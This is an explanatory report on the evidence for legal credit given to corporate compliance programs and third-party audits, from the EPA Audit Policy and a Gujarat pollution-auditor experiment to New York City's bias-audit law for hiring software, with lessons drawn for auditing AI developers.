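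The evidence at the time was thin and mostly discouraging. More than 90% of the largest American companies had an ethics code, but 57 employees interviewed at four large Canadian companies could name almost no occasions when their company's code had changed what they did. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of program the sentencing guidelines describe, and none showed that such programs deter lawbreaking. One found little relationship between the conduct codes of 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them. Another, on workplace safety, found that companies with more of the recommended features had no fewer violations overall and had more willful and repeated violations, which managers are most likely to know about.

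These studies are too weak to support Krawiec's conclusion. The data on the 485 corporations run from 1973 to 1980, a decade before the guidelines existed. A company that safety inspectors repeatedly catch breaking rules also has a reason to expand its compliance program, which would produce the same correlation without any deceit. Still, after a decade of legal credit for compliance, nobody had good evidence that the programs it rewarded prevented crime.

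### When judges take the procedure as proof

Employment law offers a better test of whether judges can recognize a cosmetic program. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger et al., 2011) analyzed 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to infer from the mere existence of a grievance procedure, an anti-harassment policy or a formal system for evaluating staff that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something nobody can observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

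Edelman's explanation, which she called legal endogeneity, is that companies in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them. Civil rights statutes are vague about what an employer must do, so personnel managers and lawyers invented procedures to show good faith. As the procedures spread, judges came to see them as signs of a law-abiding employer, although none of the statutes required them.

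In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to test whether this affected who won. Trained law students recorded each time a judge relied on a procedure without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Employers were much more likely to win these cases, even after the researchers allowed for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the number of procedures the judge had examined and found adequate. The effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees.

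In one case, a hospital dismissed a man in what it called a reduction in force, though he was the only person to lose his job. A trial court found race discrimination. The appeal court reversed the ruling, noting that he had never used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless". Other judges examined employers' policies more closely. A power company cited its anti-nepotism policy for refusing to promote a woman married to another employee. The court found that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives also worked there, and ruled in her favor.

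Krieger and colleagues did not try to establish which employers had discriminated, so their figures don't measure how many wrongly escaped liability. But the figures do show that an untested procedure can help a company in court.

### Harassment procedures that protect the employer

In 1998 the Supreme Court made this kind of credit explicit for sexual harassment. If a supervisor creates a hostile workplace but does not fire, demote or otherwise formally penalize the victim, the employer can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. Lawyers call this the Faragher/Ellerth defense, after the two cases that established it.

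The Court did not say that having a policy was enough, but many lower courts came close, according to Krawiec. One appeals court ruled for an employer that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In another case, the policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and did not protect her from retaliation. The judge accepted it anyway, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

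By 2002, 98% of the employers that the sociologists Dobbin and Kalev surveyed had a grievance procedure for harassment, and 82% trained their managers (Harvard Gazette, 2019). Complaints are a poor measure of whether these programs work, since a good program may bring more of them. But harassment drives women to quit, so Dobbin and Kalev examined how the share of women among managers changed after companies adopted each kind of program (*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, 2019).

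After companies introduced grievance procedures, the share of women in management fell. Surveys suggest this happened because people who file complaints often face retaliation. Training that treated ordinary employees as suspects could also backfire. But training managers to recognize harassment and step in raised white women's share of management jobs by more than 6%, according to Dobbin and Kalev (2020).

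The share of women managers is an indirect measure, and a company may adopt a grievance procedure because it already has a harassment problem. But if the findings are even roughly right, the Faragher/Ellerth defense makes employees choose between using the procedure, which risks retaliation, and avoiding it, which may lose them their case. The employer gets legal credit both for the manager training that seems to help and for the grievance procedure that seems to do harm. Judges could correct this by asking what happened to the last ten people who complained.

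### Privacy programs and the Facebook assessments

Ari Waldman applied Edelman's account to technology companies in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws are often vague too, and companies respond by appointing privacy officers, filling in impact assessments and buying software that promises compliance. Waldman argues that these symbols are coming to replace actual protection of users. The article doesn't measure whether people's data became safer, so it is better evidence of how companies satisfy privacy law than of how users are affected.

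Facebook's experience supports Waldman's argument. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, finalized in 2012, required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of its users without their consent.

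Despite the favorable assessment, the Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. It also required future assessors to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely primarily on what management told them. The assessments did not prevent the harm or protect Facebook from blame, although they may have delayed the penalty.

### Self-policing that went with real improvement

The best evidence in favor of compliance credit comes from pollution enforcement. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. Environmental fines usually have two parts, one to take back the money a company saved by breaking the rules and another to punish it. The EPA waives the punitive part if the company found the violation through an audit or a regular system of checks, and cuts it by 75% if the company found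 the violation some other way. The company must report the violation within days, normally fix it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The policy does not cover repeat violations or those that cause serious actual harm.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations under the policy later complied better and improved their environmental performance. EPA inspectors also shifted their attention away from these facilities, which was reasonable on this evidence.

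Short and Toffel also found that these promises often depended on outside pressure. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) showed that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. Credit therefore seems to work least well on the companies that most need to change their conduct.

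Another reason for caution is that facilities chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. Companies may also disclose mainly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed ones were typically minor and more often about paperwork than emissions. A regulator that counts disclosures could therefore easily overestimate how much the policy reduces pollution.

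Evidence from company hotlines also suggests that a compliance program can help if people use it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. Nearly every large company has a hotline, so having one is little evidence that its compliance program works. Companies where employees trust the hotline enough to use it probably differ in other ways too, so the hotline may account for only part of the difference in fines and lawsuits.

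### Ohio's untested bargain

Cybersecurity safe harbors are the nearest model for a law that would protect audited AI developers from lawsuits. Ohio's 2018 law gives companies a defense against claims that poor security caused a data breach if they follow a recognized standard, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The security program must be in writing, and what counts as sufficient depends on the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of the data. The law does not generally require an outside audit, so a judge or jury may be the first outsider to examine the program closely.

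Other states have copied the idea, though some offer less protection. Utah adopted a similar defense in 2021, and Iowa followed in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a bill offering broader protection, objecting that it would encourage companies to do the minimum and could leave people's data less secure.

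Seven years of Ohio's law have shown lawmakers how to draft such a law, but nobody seems to have published a study of whether it reduced breaches. Few if any companies seem to have won a case by relying on it, since most data-breach suits end in a settlement or an early dismissal, before a company has to prove anything about its program. A good study would be difficult because an Ohio company with customers elsewhere can be sued in states without the defense, which weakens the incentive researchers would be trying to measure. As with audits, better security may also lead to more recorded incidents at first.

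Much of the stronger evidence on other programs is old. The court opinions Krieger and colleagues studied end in 1999, Dobbin and Kalev's survey in 2002, and Short and Toffel's Clean Air Act data in 2003. Since then, companies, judges and prosecutors may have become better at judging programs, or companies may have become better at faking them. The Justice Department's 2026 policy is too new for anyone to know its effects.

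### When credit buys conduct

Compliance credit is most likely to change conduct when a company has to earn it by doing something a cosmetic program can't do. The EPA gives credit when a company finds, reports and fixes a particular violation, and an inspector can check the repair. Ohio gives credit for having a program that resembles a standard, and some judges give credit for an anti-harassment policy without asking what happened to the people who complained. A company can satisfy Ohio or these judges with good documents, which may cost less than doing what the documents describe.

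Even well-designed credit is worth little if the company doesn't expect to be caught. In the earlier example, a real program with self-reporting saved the company $765,000 when the government had a 20% chance of discovering an offense on its own. If that chance is only 5%, the expected fine without a program falls to $210,000 and the saving to $135,000. A serious compliance program can easily cost more than that, and in that case the company would be better off without one. This may explain why self-policing worked best where regulators were already paying attention.

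A legislature that wanted to reward AI audits could give developers credit for disclosing and correcting faults rather than for passing the audit. It would also have to fund a regulator that sometimes finds faults first.

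## Do auditors report honestly when the company they audit pays them?

Legal credit for audits makes sense only if auditors report what they find, and many have a reason not to. The audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient rival. But auditors also have reasons to be honest, including professional pride, their reputation among the people who read the report and the risk that an injured person will sue them. The best evidence on which incentives are stronger comes from factories in India.

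### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need technical qualifications and may audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can disqualify an auditor who files a false report, and it can close a plant that doesn't submit a report.

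By the late 2000s, the regulator thought the audit reports were inaccurate and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors and plants said that 10,000 would buy one. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

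*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

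Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor instead of letting it choose one. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. For back-checks, engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a random 20% of sites, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

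In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks, and paid the best half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000. This kept the average fee at 45,000.

### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were clearest for dust and soot from boilers, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

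The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the back-checks did not, as they would have if plants were spending just enough on filters to pass. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a figure a little below the limit without measuring.

Under the old rules, 29% of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. For dust and soot, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while back-checks found only 14% there.

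Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported a pollutant within the limit about 18 percentage points less often under the new rules than under the old ones. Gujarat's existing auditors could therefore do the job when they had reason to, so the state didn't need to find better ones.

### Where pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, one common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per liter. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the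 legal limit of 30.

Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Neither the change in air pollution nor the rise in the share of readings within the limit was large enough to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and many of them probably remained over the limit.

The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit. Honest audits made the regulator more likely to learn of a violation, but plants cleaned up only where they would otherwise face a serious penalty.

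The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. It depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the estimated fall in emissions from 0.21 to about 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations, but the true effect could be much smaller than 0.21.

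### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one alone. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% fall in false reports. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, auditors might pocket a higher fee or return it to the plant as a discount. Even with back-checks, auditors would still compete for clients by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

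Two patterns hint at which parts of the new rules mattered. At plants under those rules, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules soon after a back-check elsewhere, perhaps because they began to suspect that the colleges might check those plants too. Both patterns rest on timing rather than random assignment, so something else may have changed at the same moment.

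The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. Around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source of funding. They tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300.

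### Auditors who compete for customers

Plants in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor. Drivers in New York State can do the same, because private garages test whether their cars meet emissions rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing their cars. Repairs for a regular customer are worth far more than the test fee, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

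After allowing for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood, the researchers found that a garage passed more cars when it had more rivals within 0.2 miles. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only 7% of cars fail, so for each extra rival, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

The effect is small, and the data do not show any individual garage cheating. But the pattern is hard to explain if every garage tested honestly. The 442 facilities that test only their own fleets, such as police cars and utility trucks, were no more lenient when other garages were close by. Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages, didn't benefit from competition either. New garages, which most need to attract customers, responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones.

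Competition also mattered much less when the test was hard to fake. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's diagnostic computer just before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to pass with two of these checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Garages had the same motive to please both groups of drivers, but the stricter rule made it harder to fake a pass for the newer cars.

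In 2010, New York officials also made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on garages, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109 more.

### Who pays, and who visits, in factory audits

Clothing and toy brands often hire auditors to check conditions in their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays and sometimes the factory does, so the two can be compared. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for problems such as child labor, underpayment and blocked fire exits, and recorded 6.5 violations on average. The researchers compared audits of the same factory so that permanent differences between factories could not distort the results. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations (5.9 instead of 6.5).

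That is a much smaller distortion than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so an auditor who went easy on a factory could lose the brand's business even if the factory paid. If this explanation is right, control over the auditor's future work matters more than who pays. However, nobody back-checked these audits, so nobody knows how many violations the factories had. Auditors may have missed or left out many of them no matter who paid.

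The auditors' background mattered about as much as who paid them. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. More experienced teams reported more violations, though each additional year added less. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses than usual found about one more violation. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Surprise visits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference may be due to chance.

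All of these effects can occur without anyone lying. An auditor who returns to a factory may recheck last year's problems and overlook new ones, or may have come to like the manager. Independence rules that deal only with fees would not address either problem.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, made jeans, mostly for the German discount chain KiK. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified the factory under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions that covers health and safety as well as child labor, hours and pay. RINA relied on inspections by a local contractor. On September 11 the factory burned down and more than 250 people died. Some could not get out because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred. Short and colleagues point out that these conditions clearly violated the standard.

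An inspector needs no special expertise to notice these faults. Locked exits were a routine item on the checklist of the auditing company that Short and colleagues studied. Managers can unlock a door for an announced visit, but bars on the windows are much harder to hide.

In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire after the factory's owners refused to pay extortion money. Arson doesn't explain why so many workers were trapped, since fire exits have to work whatever the cause of the fire.

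The people with the most influence over the inspection had little reason to want bad news. The factory needed the certificate to win orders, the certifier and its contractor were selling a service, and the brands wanted a supplier they could defend. The workers had the greatest need for an honest report, but they were not clients of the certifier or its contractor. These incentives do not prove that money corrupted the certificate, because the inspectors may have been careless or the managers may have fooled them. A single disaster also cannot show how often certificates are wrong. A second inspection by someone with no obligation to the factory could have exposed the problem whether the cause was fraud, deception or carelessness.

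### Inspecting the financial auditors

American financial auditing has had something like back-checks since the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid huge debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to license, inspect and punish the auditors of listed companies. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to also make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the Board inspects a sample of the audits.

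The Board's inspectors judged that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. The Board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the client's accounts were false. The inspectors also read the auditor's files rather than re-examining the client's finances, whereas the Gujarat colleges measured smoke and water again. They are therefore better at catching skimped work than a well-documented false conclusion.

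The threat of inspection seems to improve audits. For years, some foreign governments kept the Board's inspectors from examining local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the Board could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups, so inspection can apparently help without changing that arrangement.

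Inspection works only if the auditor can't predict which audits will be inspected. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect. KPMG staff had improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived.

### Certificates that went with fewer injuries

The best evidence in favor of auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing safety at work and the basis for today's ISO 45001. It required companies to have certain procedures, as the ISO certificate for AI management does, but did not set a maximum number of injuries.

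In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tested whether certified US workplaces were safer. Ten certification bodies gave them details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to the podcast episode *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. The researchers linked these to a government survey of injuries from 1995 to 2016.

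Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases in which the employer had to transfer a worker or restrict their duties by 24%.

Matching can't rule out that something else caused the fall, such as a new manager who hired a certifier and replaced dangerous machines in the same year. The injury counts also come from employers. In testimony to Congress, David Michaels, who ran the federal workplace safety agency under President Obama, cited an official estimate that the survey picks up only 40% to 70% of cases. Certification may have changed how many injuries workers reported or managers recorded, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller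 than 20%.

Still, this is evidence about people getting hurt, which most research on audits lacks. It also shows that certification of a company's procedures can be associated with better results. It can't show how much the auditor contributed, because a company might have gained as much by adopting the same procedures without an auditor.

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Five years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first no outsider had to check that they did.

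*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the program reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for the size of plants and the products they made (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). He also said that joining cost little and that nobody enforced the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the program's good name and leave the expense of cleaning up to other members. King and Lenox concluded that this kind of self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

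We can't attribute all of the difference between falling injuries under OHSAS 18001 and slow progress under Responsible Care to the outside auditor. The two programs dealt with different harms in different companies, and Responsible Care lacked penalties as well as outside checks. A safety certifier provides some of each, since it checks the company and can refuse or withdraw a certificate. The trade association behind Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

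### What carries over to AI

The auditor's incentives carry over to AI most easily. Even with the Illinois rules on fees, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. That reason may be stronger in frontier AI than in Gujarat because there are so few clients. An auditor with three AI developers would lose a third of its business if one left, compared with a fifteenth for an audit team with 15 factories. Licensing more auditors could make this worse if they compete for the same few developers, as the New York garages compete for drivers.

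Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. They worked in Gujarat because two honest people who measure the same chimney get roughly the same number, and because the law sets a limit on that number. Some AI audits have the first advantage. A second auditor can recalculate the ratios in a hiring-bias audit from the same data. A developer can also keep an exact copy of the model it gave the first auditor so that a second auditor can repeat the tests, whereas a boiler's past emissions can't be measured again.

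Many questions about frontier models can't be answered with a meter reading. If one evaluator finds that a model can help plan a cyberattack and another finds that it can't, both may be honest, because one may have tried harder or known better prompts. A regulator therefore couldn't treat the disagreement as a sign of false reporting. If the regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with the back-check, as the researchers did in Gujarat, evaluators might all learn to use the same standard tests and stop looking for anything unusual.

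AI auditors often have no agreed standard to apply. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that nearly all of them had specific standards. They warn that AI audits could become like audits of companies' social and environmental records, where the criteria are often so vague that a favorable report means little. An auditor with vague criteria can please a client by interpreting them leniently, without falsifying anything.

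At Gujarat's back-check rate of 20%, an auditor with three clients would face about three back-checks in five years, too few to tell a dishonest auditor from an unlucky one. But there are so few developers that a regulator could back-check every audit. Random assignment would need adjusting too, since an auditor may take months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields like this one. The drawback, as the factory audits show, is that auditors who return to the same place tend to report less.

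Some of an AI developer's conduct is about as easy to verify as a pollution reading. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised before a release, how many incidents its logs contain, and whether it fixed a known fault by the date it gave. A second auditor checking the same records should get the same answers. But whether the company promised the right tests is a matter of judgment, so a second auditor can only add another opinion on that question.

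## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent audits of commercial AI. Its experience shows that an honest auditor is not enough if employers can decide whether they need an audit and a bad result has no required consequences.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, for instance by ranking résumés or scoring recorded interviews. They must get an independent bias audit of the software every year, post a summary on their website, and tell applicants that they use the software and how to request a different kind of assessment. They can refuse that request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires them to agree.

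Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year could cost up to $547,500. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant.

The law doesn't require employers to fix or stop using a tool that an audit shows to be biased. The idea was that publicity would be enough, because applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would then want fairer tools. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but other agencies and the courts enforce it.

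The duty to get an audit originally fell on the vendors that build the tools. *Code & conduct* (2024), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that after lobbying by large employers and vendors, the duty moved to employers and the definition of a covered tool became narrower. Under the final rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a résumé and a reference can decide that it needs no audit, while another employer using the same software might have to get one.

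### The impact ratio

Under the law, auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 21/30, or 0.70. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio doesn't prove whether an employer discriminated. New York's law requires auditors to report it but sets no minimum.

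Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, which can miss a gap among the best scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The women's ratio, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 are men, then 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview, and the women's ratio is 0.33. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticize the use of the median for this reason, noting that employers set their own cut-offs.

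### How pooled data can hide a problem

Employers that use the same tool may combine their data in a single audit. In this example, two of them do:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer one | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer two | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 240 of 1,100 (21.8%) | 230 of 1,100 (20.9%) | 0.96 |

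Employer one selects women at half the rate of men, yet it can publish a ratio of 0.96 because the figure pools its applicants with those of employer two, which has ten times as many. The auditor has neither made a mistake nor lied. Employer one may use a higher cut-off or hire for different jobs, but its applicants can't learn that from the pooled figure.

The city's rules let an employer rely on data pooled from several employers if it gives the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for that employer's share of the pool. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers of the posted audits often could not tell how large that share was. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's software that seemed to share some results.

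An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. About one in six reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats people.

### Searching for the audits

The law produced very few public audits. About ten weeks after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

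That autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The researchers drew their sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and added some already known to have published audits, so the share among all the city's employers could well be lower.

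These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. If researchers found no audit for an employer, it might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have hidden the audit on its website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many others were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

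The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has no public collection of the audits, whereas Gujarat's pollution regulator knew which factories owed it a report. Gerchick and colleagues therefore spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for New York's audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The companies that posted them included about 2% of the Fortune 500. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that the employer uses the tool.

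### What the published audits reported

The two studies may describe much the same tools, although they seem to disagree about how much bias the audits revealed. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios and found only nine below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied. A single audit can report up to 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and every combination of the two. If each ratio independently had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of the audits reporting all 23 would contain at least one ratio below that level.

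All the low ratios in the larger study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Some are probably due to chance, because a few decisions can greatly change the ratio for a small group. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which makes statistical sense but means that many audits included no results for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

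Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio is 1.0. If all 50 were rejected women, the true selection rate for women would be 30 of 150, or 20%, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave enough information, and found that in this unlikely worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still far too high to treat a published ratio as reliable.

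Some companies made strong claims anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit didn't say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

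### Why employers stayed silent

*Code & conduct* draws on interviews with auditors and other experts, which *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analyzes in more detail. The researchers spoke to 16 people and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The calculation was easy, but getting the data was much harder because many employers didn't record applicants' race or sex and some vendors were reluctant to share what they had. One company assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. Some auditors guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules prohibit.

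Several auditors had completed audits that their clients chose not to publish. An interviewee who had worked with a vendor said that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", because it would invite a lawsuit. The law offered no protection to employers who published. Other clients were waiting to see whether the city would fine anyone.

A hypothetical example shows why waiting made sense. Suppose an employer's audit finds a ratio of 0.70, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million discrimination judgment by one percentage point. Publishing then has an expected cost of $50,000, so hiding the audit is cheaper unless the employer thinks it has more than about a 9% chance of paying the maximum yearly fine of $547,500. That risk mostly disappears if the employer can plausibly argue that the law doesn't cover its tool. A plaintiff might also obtain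 an unpublished audit through discovery, so the employer may prefer not to commission one.

Wright and colleagues found one case that fits this account. An employer had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may instead have stopped using the tool in New York.

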